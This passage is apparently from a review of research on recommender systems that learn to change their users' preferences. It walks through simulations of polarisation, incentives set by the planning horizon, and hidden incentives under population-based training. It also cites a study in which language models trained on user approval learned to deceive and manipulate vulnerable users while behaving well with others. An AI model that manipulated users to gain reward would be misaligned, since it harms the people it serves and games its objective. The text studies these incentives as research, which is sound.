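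Read literally, Definition 2 also covers some agents that leave their users unchanged. In the earlier example, the app shows an honest headline because clickbait would destroy the reader's trust and reduce later clicks. If headlines could not affect trust, training would favour clickbait, which would get $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$ expected clicks against 1.1 for the honest headline. Because the two policies differ, the app counts as exploiting tampering, even though its reader's trust never changes. The definition covers any policy chosen in light of its effects on the user, including one chosen because it avoids changing her.

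*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that we should not try to prevent all preference change, because users often agree to it. Someone who asks a music app to teach her to enjoy jazz wants it to choose songs for their effect on her taste. Definition 2 also makes no exception for changes that the user has asked for.

### The simulated readers

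In the simulation, an episode consists of 30 recommendations to one user. At each step the agent recommends a post from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks. The user state $\theta$ is just three numbers, the probabilities of clicking on a post from each source. There are five types of user:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
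|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. They capped the probabilities at an arbitrary 0.75 so that nobody would end up clicking on every post from their own side.

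The agent does not observe these probabilities. Its state is six counts: how many posts it has recommended from each source, and how many of those the user has clicked. Each training episode uses one of the five users, picked at random. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last post counts for about 97% as much as a click on the first.

The learning algorithm was tabular Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it updates the entry:

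$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets how much the estimate moves. Suppose a strong-left user ignores a right-wing post. The reward is 0, but the next state has a higher count of right-wing posts. If left-wing posts have tended to get many clicks in such states, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is large, and the update can raise the estimated value of showing the right-wing post. The update can therefore credit a post for later clicks that it made more likely, even though the table does not record users' opinions.

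Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing posts and recording clicks to profile them. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which got few clicks but polarised these users. In the remaining half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users clicked on more often once polarised. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left-wing and right-wing posts swapped. Retraining the agent several times led to the same strategy, with small variations.

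The centrist user was the exception. The agent could not increase her clicks by polarising her, and it recommended posts roughly in proportion to her initial tastes. So it had not simply learned to show everyone political posts they disliked.

The strategy also appeared with four users who were not in the training, including an "extremely left" user with click probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, and a "left anti-centrist" user with 0.35, 0.05 and 0.2. This test is weaker than it may seem because the table has entries for click histories, not users, and an extremely left user produces many of the same histories as a strong-left one. The test shows that the strategy does not require an exact match to a familiar user, but all of the new users still obeyed the same polarisation rule.

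### How much the environment guaranteed

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so we can't learn from it whether real posts polarise real people. They acknowledge this, and say they wanted a setting in which an agent could tamper so that they could test whether it would learn to. The simulated users are also unusually easy to exploit, because they never leave the platform in annoyance and their increased appetite for their own side's posts never fades during the episode.

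The choice of algorithm also favoured the result. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the tabular method because it provably converges to the best policy. Industrial recommenders need deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network and might settle on a good policy that does not involve tampering. The experiment was therefore almost bound to produce tampering if tampering was the best policy in its environment.

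This guarantee requires the state to contain everything relevant about the past, but the six counts leave out the order of events. Five clicks on left-wing posts before any right-wing post suggest a stronger initial leaning than five clicks after the user has been polarised, but both histories can produce the same counts. The guarantee also requires the agent to keep revisiting all the relevant states, and the counts allow about 1.9 million different states. So the experiment was still informative. It showed that crude counts of recommendations and clicks are enough for an agent to discover a plan that gives up clicks for about a quarter of an episode to gain more later.

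An earlier version of the paper concluded that recommenders built entirely with reinforcement learning were unlikely to be both safe and commercially viable. The later version urges "significant caution" until developers have practical designs that protect against tampering. The milder conclusion fits the evidence better, since the experiment shows that tampering is possible but doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

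### A small gain in clicks

The paper compares the learned policy with a baseline similar to a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options gives the most reward without planning for its effects on later choices. The baseline recommends the first ten posts at random and then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. It received about as much reward as the learned policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training led to tampering even though a safer policy would have done about as well.

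Tampering may add only about 0.6 clicks per episode for the strong-left user, according to a rough calculation. Suppose the agent splits its first eight posts evenly between the left-wing and centrist sources, which brings in 2 clicks on average. If it then shows only left-wing posts, it gets another 8.8 clicks from the remaining 22, for a total of 10.8. If it first shows seven right-wing posts, it gets 0.7 clicks from them and raises the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to about 0.58. The last 15 posts then bring in 8.7 clicks, for a total of 11.4. Seven is the best number of right-wing posts to show at that point, which matches the length of the polarising phase in the simulation.

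The gain would be larger if the agent did not have to infer the user's political leaning. For a user known from the start to be strongly left-wing, opening with ten right-wing posts would yield about 14.7 clicks on average, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing posts.

The baseline itself polarises users to some extent. About a third of its ten random posts are right-wing, which alone raises the strong-left user's click probability from 0.4 to about 0.48. If the baseline then always chose the left-wing source, it would get about 11.7 clicks, some of them due to this accidental polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that such a policy may make a few polarising recommendations by chance. We therefore cannot infer from the near-tie how much reward an agent would lose by leaving users unchanged.

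The near-tie suggests that reinforcement learning can do users serious harm for a small gain in reward, because the reward does not include that harm. It also suggests that the incentive, worth half a click, could disappear if users lost patience slightly sooner or if designers added a small penalty for unwanted posts.

### The comparison that Definition 2 requires

To apply Definition 2 directly, researchers would train a second agent in a copy of the environment where recommendations do not affect preferences. Creating that copy in the simulation would only require setting the polarisation factor to 1. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report such a run. They infer exploitation from the learned policy's behaviour and compare its reward only with those of the random policy and the bandit-like baseline.

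The inference is strong. If preferences were fixed, an agent that had already identified a strong-left user would have no reason to spend a quarter of the episode showing her posts she clicks on one time in ten. The centrist user is also a partial control, because the same training did not lead to a polarising phase for someone the agent could not polarise. But she differs from the other users in her tastes as well as in how she responds to posts, so comparing her with them cannot replace the missing run.

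A second training run would also show how much of the difference between policies is noise. Definition 2 requires only one state in which the policies disagree, and two runs of the same training will probably disagree somewhere among 1.9 million states, which would be enough to satisfy the definition. A usable test would have to check whether cutting the link changes the policy more than retraining does, and whether the changes occur in states that users reach.

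A different simulation, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), came closer to this comparison. The simulated users become more interested in whatever topics they see, and a selection process periodically replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. In one condition, this process scored recommenders as if users' preferences had not changed. Preferences then drifted less than under ordinary training, and the recommenders were about as accurate. This suggests that the incentive caused part of the drift. Much of the drift remained, however, and even random recommendations caused some. The experiment is related evidence rather than a replication, because it measured how far users' preferences moved, whereas Definition 2 concerns whether the agent chooses different items.

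### Deep learning and richer users

Kasirzadeh and Evans called for replications with deep Q-learning, more sources, longer episodes and more realistic users. Matthew Sparr's 2022 master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, took up most of these suggestions. Each simulated user has a political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and the agent chooses among seven types of content, from far left to far right. A user's belief moves towards a post that is fairly close to it and away from one that is very distant. The effect is stronger for users who have clicked more often. Dissatisfied users can leave.

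Sparr trained three agents with deep Q-learning and tested them on 1,000 simulated users, along with a random policy and a hand-written baseline that identifies what each user clicks on and keeps recommending it.

| Policy | Clicks that earned a reward in training | Click rate | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No training | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written baseline | No training | 0.61 | 0.20 |
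| Ordinary agent | All | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Polarising agent | Far left and far right only | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Depolarising agent | Lean left, centre and lean right only | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The agent rewarded for every click did not reproduce the tampering strategy. It shifted beliefs little on average and got about as many clicks as the baseline. However, it gathered users around two points near the existing peaks of left-wing and right-wing opinion. Sparr notes that this could count as more polarisation, although fewer users held extreme views.

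Sparr's result differs from the original because the two simulations model clicks differently. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, polarised users click more, so the agent can gain clicks by polarising users. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the post and the user's belief. A moderate who sees moderate posts therefore clicks about as often as an extremist who sees extreme ones, and the agent gains little by turning one into the other.

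When only some clicks earned a reward, deep Q-learning did learn to change users. The polarising agent first showed left-leaning and right-leaning users posts that matched their views, which made them more engaged and easier to influence. Then it switched to extreme posts. It moved at least half of the centrists to one extreme or the other, but nearly half of them quit. So a neural network can learn a multi-stage tampering strategy even when users can quit. But Sparr chose the rewards to encourage this, and the ordinary reward for clicks did not produce it.

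*Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) goes further by making influence the stated goal. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another deep reinforcement-learning method, with a reward that falls as users' opinions get further from a chosen target. Such an agent can help us understand deliberate manipulation, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would start to influence opinions to get more clicks.

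The 2022 study of preference shifts by Carroll and colleagues is a better test of that, because its agent was trained on engagement alone. The simulated users choose items partly at random, but less randomly when their preferences are in certain regions. They also adjust their preferences towards what they expect the recommender to offer. Users with preferences in those regions engage more, so the simulation builds in Russell's idea that predictable users are worth more. An agent trained with PPO to maximise long-term engagement drove most users' preferences into one region. It earned 7.49 units of engagement per user, compared with 5.71 for a myopic agent, which also shifted preferences but less strongly.

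Carroll and colleagues also scored the recommended items by users' initial preferences. The long-term agent's recommendations scored −0.08 and the myopic agent's scored 1.99. The long-term agent's higher engagement therefore came from users whose tastes had shifted to fit its recommendations. This confirms that tampering for engagement does not depend on tabular Q-learning or on the polarisation rule. But the researchers say they, too, chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate.

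### Language models as users and as agents

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trains a language model as the agent, with simulated user approval, such as a thumbs up, as the reward. The models reliably learned to get approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The Q-learning agent similarly learned which users it could polarise and left the centrist alone. In both cases, an average over all users could hide the effect on the few who are manipulated. However, the language models did not have to change a user's lasting preferences to get a thumbs up, so the experiment supports a broader worry about training on user feedback more directly than it supports the claim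 about $\theta$.

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) uses language models to simulate users who talk to each other in ordinary language and whose opinions change over time. Recommending new contacts, or showing posts to additional people, raised average polarisation and extremity by up to 0.12 compared with no recommendations. These results measure the effects of recommendations, and even much larger effects would not show that a recommender has an incentive to change its users.

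*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) instead tests a reinforcement-learning recommender over ten turns with a simulated user whose responses depend on past interactions. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in the interaction history to one-star ratings, the simulated user's interest in related items fell sharply. The test compares cumulative reward, which can rise because the agent serves existing tastes better or because it creates tastes that are easier to serve. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the agent with a second one trained with a user whose tastes stay fixed. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for users simulated by language models, or for the five simulated readers in the original experiment.

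## Does a longer horizon create the incentive or remove it?

The agent that learned to polarise simulated readers planned over 30 recommendations. One response is to build recommenders that look less far ahead, as several researchers recommend. Others, including engineers at YouTube, have lengthened the horizon because they expected it to serve users better. In their paper on dynamic-reward MDPs, Carroll and colleagues trace the disagreement to three effects. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost in exerting it. Both effects can create an incentive to influence users. A longer horizon can also remove that incentive, because the sum the agent maximises then includes harms that appear late.

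### What a short horizon rules out

Suppose we train the news app on episodes of four stories. Changing the reader's taste takes five sensational stories, so the app never collects a click that depends on the change, and training can't reward it for causing that change. Longer episodes only add possibilities, because an agent with thirty steps can do everything it could do in four. But as Carroll and colleagues note, short episodes rule out teaching someone a complex concept as well as manipulating their preferences, if both take more steps than the agent has.

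How much protection this gives depends on what happens when the horizon runs out. $H$ can be the length of an episode, after which the interaction ends. It can also be a planning depth, where the agent works out the best $H$ steps, takes the first one, and then plans again for the same user. An agent that plans four stories ahead can still show a reader five sensational stories in a row if each looked best at the time for reasons unrelated to changing her taste. Her taste then changes even though no plan included the change. Some training methods can also accidentally reward long-term influence in agents meant to be myopic.

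### Influence as an investment

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system can change Bob in one step, so the horizon matters only because the change costs something. In his natural state, Bob gives a step 10 points if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 for nothing and 100 for another conspiracy theory. Under real-time reward, always showing him conspiracy theories therefore costs 100 points once and earns 100 per step afterwards, while doing nothing earns 10 per step:

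$$-100 + 100(H-1) \quad \text{against} \quad 10H.$$

With a horizon of one step, influencing the user scores −100 points and not influencing them scores 10. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20. Influence scores higher from $H = 3$, where the totals are 100 and 30, and at $H = 30$ they are 2,800 and 300. If we use discounting instead of a cut-off, influence scores higher once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.55, far below the 0.999 used in the polarisation simulation.

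Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes being nudged, but once she is energised she wants more nudges. A designer who cuts the horizon to two steps to protect Bob also removes the trainer's incentive to nudge Diana.

Many kinds of influence work gradually, and then the horizon also determines how much influence is worthwhile. The following calculation is an illustration, with numbers adapted from the strong-left reader in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. A user clicks on content from her own side with probability 0.4 and on opposing content with probability 0.1. Each opposing item multiplies the 0.4 by 1.1, up to a maximum of 0.75. If the agent shows $k$ opposing items first and own-side content after that, the expected number of clicks is

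$$0.1k + (H-k)\min(0.4 \times 1.1^k,\ 0.75).$$

| Horizon | Opposing items in the best plan | Expected clicks | Clicks from own-side content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| 12 | 3 | 5.09 | 4.80 |
| 15 | 6 | 6.98 | 6.00 |
| 22 | 7 | 11.95 | 8.80 |
| 30 | 7 | 17.95 | 12.00 |

Showing a single opposing item loses the agent 0.3 clicks at that step and adds 0.04 clicks to every later step. The agent needs eight later steps to make up the loss, so showing the item first increases total clicks at $H = 9$. The gain there is 0.02 clicks, and with noisy training the agent would probably not learn to pursue it. By $H = 30$, the best plan shows seven opposing items and gets almost 50% more clicks than leaving the user alone.

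The threshold is sensitive to how strongly the user reacts. In the original simulation, the multiplier averaged 1.055, not 1.1. With that value, one opposing item doesn't produce a net gain until $H = 15$.

### When influence must eventually pay

Theorem 1 in the paper by Carroll and colleagues gives conditions under which a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. It covers DR-MDPs with finitely many states and actions and exactly two reward functions, one for the user's initial state $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and one for a changed state $\theta_{\text{new}}$. Transitions are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The user changes only if the agent takes a specific influence action in a specific reachable state, and she can never change back. The theorem also assumes that the inaction policy does not include the influence action.

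The last condition concerns average reward. Write $\bar r$ for the real-time reward per step that a policy earns on average over an unlimited future, $s'$ for the state just after the influence action, and $\Pi_0$ for the policies that never change the user. There must be some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\epsilon$ for which

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \epsilon.$$

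The changed user must yield over $\epsilon$ more reward per step than the unchanged user ever could. If all this holds, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the user, for every large enough $H$.

The proof compares a bounded cost with a gain that keeps growing. Getting to the influence action and taking it uses up a fixed number of steps, so whatever the agent loses in them does not depend on $H$. In a finite, deterministic system every fixed policy ends up repeating a cycle, which means that its reward settles down to a definite average. The best total without influence can exceed $H$ times the best average only by a fixed amount. If $C$ stands for all of these fixed amounts together, influence gains at least

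$$\epsilon H - C,$$

which is positive once $H$ is greater than $C/\epsilon$.

The news app fits these conditions if we take expected clicks as the reward and assume that the reader never loses her taste for sensational stories. She gives the app 0.8 expected clicks per story after the change and 0.5 before it, a gap of 0.3. The fixed loss is 2.5 clicks: the one click the app loses over the first five stories, plus the 1.5 clicks of extra engagement it does not yet get from them. Influence therefore increases total expected clicks when $0.3H$ exceeds 2.5, which first happens at the ninth story.

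Bob doesn't meet these conditions, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. The system still earns more reward by influencing him, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But when preferences drift back, the system may have to keep giving up reward to maintain the change, and the argument from a one-time loss no longer applies.

The gap must be positive because, when it is zero, lengthening the horizon may never settle whether influence is optimal. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a changed user yields 1 point at every step, while an unchanged user yields a small fraction of a point and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Both average 1 point per step, so the gap is zero. Influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one.

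The theorem assumes that changed users are worth more, and whether that is true of any real platform is an empirical question. If it is true, a long enough horizon creates the incentive to change users, however large the one-off loss from doing so. But that horizon may be very long. If changed users give 0.001 more clicks per item and changing them loses ten clicks, the system would need to recommend more than 10,000 items to gain clicks overall.

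### Costs that arrive late

With clickbait, the myopic choice is the harmful one, and Carroll and colleagues use it as their example of damage that a short horizon does not account for. We can extend the earlier example of the app that preserves trust to more steps. At each step, a trusting reader clicks on news with probability 0.5 and on clickbait with probability 0.8. But clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and she then clicks on whatever she is shown with probability 0.1.

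A myopic agent shows clickbait because it brings in 0.8 clicks at the first step, compared with 0.5 for news. An agent with a two-step horizon gets 0.9 clicks if it starts with clickbait and 1.3 if it shows news first and clickbait second. Over thirty steps, constant clickbait brings in 3.7 clicks and constant news 15. The longer horizon improves the agent's behaviour here without any change to the reward, because the reader's loss of trust eventually reduces the agent's clicks.

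The two-step plan still ends with clickbait, and so does the best thirty-step plan, which earns 15.3 clicks. If the episode ends when the plan does, the agent loses nothing by disappointing the reader on the last step. A myopic agent treats every step as the last. An agent that plans at least two steps ahead and replans after every step never reaches the last step of a plan, so it always shows news.

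This distinction also matters for myopic agents. The definition of an influence incentive compares the user's states from the first step of the episode to the last, so it doesn't count a change caused by the final action. On a strict reading, a one-step episode therefore cannot contain any influence. The claim that a myopic agent has an incentive to disillusion its readers only makes sense for a service that keeps running and has readers who come back.

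Recommenders that optimise over a session are in between, since the session ends but the listener returns the next day. Such a system has some incentive to save clickbait for the end of a session, if it can predict when the session will end.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* provides some evidence that session-level training helps a recommender avoid items with negative long-term value. A model trained only to predict the next item was more prone to retrieve such items than a model trained on the whole session's reward. However, a third model also avoided them without a longer horizon, by learning to predict only the items that users had responded to positively.

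### Why YouTube wanted a longer horizon

The advice conflicts because it addresses different kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Krueger and others, and their own earlier work on manipulation, as arguments for myopic systems. That work addresses influence that gives up reward now for more reward later, which a system with a short horizon has no incentive to attempt. Other papers describe agents that have an incentive to influence people even with a horizon of one step, and Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google, suggested in a 2019 talk that lengthening the horizon can remove some incentives. According to Carroll and colleagues' account of that talk, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and the approach worked.

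But YouTube had already acted against clickbait in 2012 in a way that did not involve planning ahead. The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) describes how creators inflated their views with exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails. YouTube responded by giving more weight to watch time than to views. Within weeks, total watch time was growing while the number of views fell. If a viewer clicks on a misleading title and leaves after ten seconds, even a myopic agent gets almost no reward when the reward is watch time, whereas it would get full reward for the click if the reward were clicks. So a better measure of the current step can sometimes substitute for a longer horizon.

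The company's researchers also had other reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), Ie, Jain and colleagues wanted a recommender that could give up some engagement now to find out what a user likes or to leave them more satisfied. Their method increased engagement compared with myopic recommendations in a live experiment on the YouTube homepage. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction* (2018), which describes another reinforcement-learning recommender at YouTube, gives users' long-term satisfaction as its aim.

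According to a less flattering account of the same period in the New York Times, YouTube's existing algorithm tended to put users in narrow niches until they got bored, so researchers looked for ways to keep them engaged for longer by steering them to other parts of the site. In her talk, Chen said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". "State" is a technical term in reinforcement learning, and Chen may have meant only a different viewing history, but her remark also fits a system that changes what people want. A YouTube spokesman said the purpose of reinforcement learning was to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias towards popular videos.

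These motives are compatible, and the engagement figures can't tell us whether YouTube was serving existing tastes better or creating new ones.

Planning ahead can also be useful when nobody's tastes change. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, a 2025 paper, gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave as soon as they see something they dislike. Both types like the first kind of content with probability about 0.8. One type likes the second kind with probability 0.95, and the other likes it with probability 0.1.

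A myopic system always shows the first kind and gets 4.01 liked items per user before the user leaves. Always showing the second kind gets 9.55. The paper proves that in other cases the myopic policy can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor. A short horizon can therefore greatly reduce the number of liked items for reasons unrelated to influence, which helps explain why companies keep trying to lengthen it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), for example, is motivated by the concern that optimising immediate engagement alone could hurt long-term value for users.

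The example also shows that a policy with higher long-term value does not necessarily treat users better. The higher-value policy drives away nine in ten users of the second type with its first item, but the users who stay make up for the loss.

### Is there a safe horizon in between?

Lengthening the horizon can create an incentive to change the user, and lengthening it further can remove that incentive. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent has to commit at the start to changing the user or leaving them alone. Leaving them alone earns 1 point per step. Changing them loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

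With a horizon of one step, the agent can't change the user. With two to five steps it can, but changing the user would leave it worse off. With six to fifteen steps, changing the user benefits the agent, and with sixteen or more it no longer does. A designer whose agent has a horizon of ten steps could therefore remove the incentive by shortening the horizon to five or lengthening it to twenty.

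Real recommenders can influence people in many ways at once, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a company that lengthens the horizon to eliminate clickbait, but in doing so makes it possible for the system to learn how to foster addiction.

We can combine two of the earlier examples to see when a safe range of planning depths exists. Suppose an app can show clickbait and can also polarise its users with opposing items, and that the two effects don't interact. If the app plans again after every step, it has an incentive to show clickbait only at a planning depth of one, and opposing items only at nine or more. Any depth from two to eight avoids both. But if readers did not begin to lose trust until the tenth item after the clickbait, the app would not account for that loss unless it planned at least eleven steps ahead. It would already have an incentive to show opposing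 items at a depth of nine, so no depth would avoid both problems.

A designer has to know how quickly each kind of influence works, and how quickly its downsides appear, to find the safe range or discover that there isn't one. A designer who knew that much about users could also try to penalise the unwanted influence directly.

### Short and long horizons when trust changes

*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) compares two horizons in a simulation where the user's trust can rise and fall. A system suggests breaks to a construction worker, who follows each suggestion with a probability equal to their current trust. The worker's health loss grows by 20% in each step without a break and shrinks by 30% in each step with one, but the employer loses some productivity when the worker takes a break.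 The objective weights health and productivity equally.

One policy minimised losses over the next two steps, using formulas derived from the model. The researchers trained the other with deep Q-learning, using 30-step episodes and a discount factor of 0.95. They trained a separate agent for each of 121 types of worker, who differed in how much their trust changed and how much ill health they considered serious.

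The long-horizon agents did better for most types of worker. For one type, the two-step policy made no suggestions at first, lost the worker's trust, and began suggesting breaks only after the worker's health had deteriorated. The long-horizon agent suggested breaks from the start and built trust. For another type, whose trust changed twice as much at each step, the long-horizon agent did worse on both trust and health at first but later overtook the two-step policy.

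Here a longer horizon created an incentive to change the user, and the change was good for the user. Building trust so that later suggestions will work still counts as user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's broad definition. For some workers, the two-step policy also had an incentive to keep trust from growing. It held back suggestions partly because greater trust would have led to more breaks, and within two steps the lost productivity outweighed the health benefit.

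The two-step policy did better than the long-horizon agents for a few types of worker. This doesn't show that looking further ahead can itself be a mistake, because the best possible policy for the long-run objective can't do worse on that objective than a two-step policy. The long-horizon agents must have fallen short because of imperfect training, their limited set of actions, or chance (the main comparison averaged only 20 simulated runs per type).

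The favourable result also depends on including the worker's health in the objective. An agent rewarded for screen time would have a similar incentive to build trust, but not the same incentive to use it for the worker's benefit. The model also makes the odd assumption that a suggestion raises trust only if the worker is still in poor enough condition afterwards, so advice that works well can make the worker trust the system less. Mollabagher and colleagues propose testing the model on real construction workers in a laboratory, but have not yet done so.

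## Does short-sighted training avoid the problem?

A system that optimises only the current step's reward has no reason to give up a click today for two clicks tomorrow. Shortening the horizon to one step should remove any incentive to change users for a later payoff. But companies compare systems, copy the successful ones and retrain them on new data. Each of these practices can reward a system for how it changed its users earlier, even if the system is short-sighted.

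Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to find out when this happens. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their name for a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its later inputs. For example, a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicted.

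In their terms, an incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve performance. It is "revealed" to a learner that, with enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. Short-sighted training is supposed to hide the incentive to change users, but the incentive is still present, so a change in the training method can reveal it.

### A game against one's past self

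The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both choices:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, much as a sensational story might lose a click now and gain more later. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But defecting always gives the higher reward at the current step, so a short-sighted learner should defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test because it is acting on an incentive that its designers meant to hide.

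A second test uses prediction instead of rewards. The learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, its error on that number goes up, but the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict.

Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of $T$ steps, PBT replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, and PBT ranked learners in the game only by their reward on the last step of the interval. Even so, learners often failed when the population was large and the interval short. Large populations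 are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give PBT more chances to copy it.

An example in the paper's appendix helps explain how this works even when $T = 1$. Five learners are cooperating, and one switches to defecting. The learners don't adjust their own behaviour, so it can change only through copying. The paper describes the first two rounds, and the later rounds follow from the same rules.

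| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Other three | Copying after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 stays a cooperator |
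| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 stays a cooperator |

By the seventh round, all five are cooperating again. Defecting brings a higher reward once, but the defector then has to play against its own defection. PBT never adds up rewards over time, but it favours learners whose earlier behaviour has left them in a good position.

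Krueger and colleagues suspected that PBT fails the test partly because it optimises over a longer period than the individual learners do, and partly because a learner's current policy is correlated with its previous action. They checked each explanation separately. When they replaced PBT with a method that maximised total reward over the last $T$ steps, learners cooperated only if $T$ was greater than 1, as the first explanation predicts.

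A further experiment tested the correlation explanation using Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no population. Such a learner estimates the average reward of each action. If both previous choices were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that repeats itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. The two averages can then stay close, so the learner keeps returning to cooperation. This happened in 10 of 30 runs when the learner started in the cooperative state with a made-up memory of a bad defection. Without these starting conditions, it always learned to defect. The result shows that Q-learning can fail the test, but not that it is likely to.

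### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user visits, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to her interests. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict the click, not to change users.

Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, and its chance of being the next visitor is proportional to $e^{g_x}$. It also has an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each article type $y$. After the recommender shows article type $\hat y$, the simulation makes two updates:

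$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003.$$

It then rescales the user type's interests, so a growing interest in one topic reduces the others. Suppose one type has an interest of 0.6 in what it sees and another has 0.2. If we ignore changes in interests, 100 visits raise their loyalties by 1.8 and 0.6. If the two types began equally common, the first is now about 3.3 times as common as the second. This part of the shift isn't user tampering, because the service has changed its audience without changing what any individual wants. The change in $W$ does alter users' interests, and it would be tampering if it served as a means to better performance.

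The researchers compared 20 learners with and without PBT, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. With PBT, accuracy improved faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A more accurate recommender might cause more drift anyway, because showing people what they like makes them more loyal, so the researchers also compared learners at the same accuracy. PBT caused more drift only above 60% accuracy, and at low accuracy it caused less. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive.

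The researchers built drift into the simulation, so some was inevitable. The evidence that selection increased the drift is more informative, but this pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Moving learners between environments

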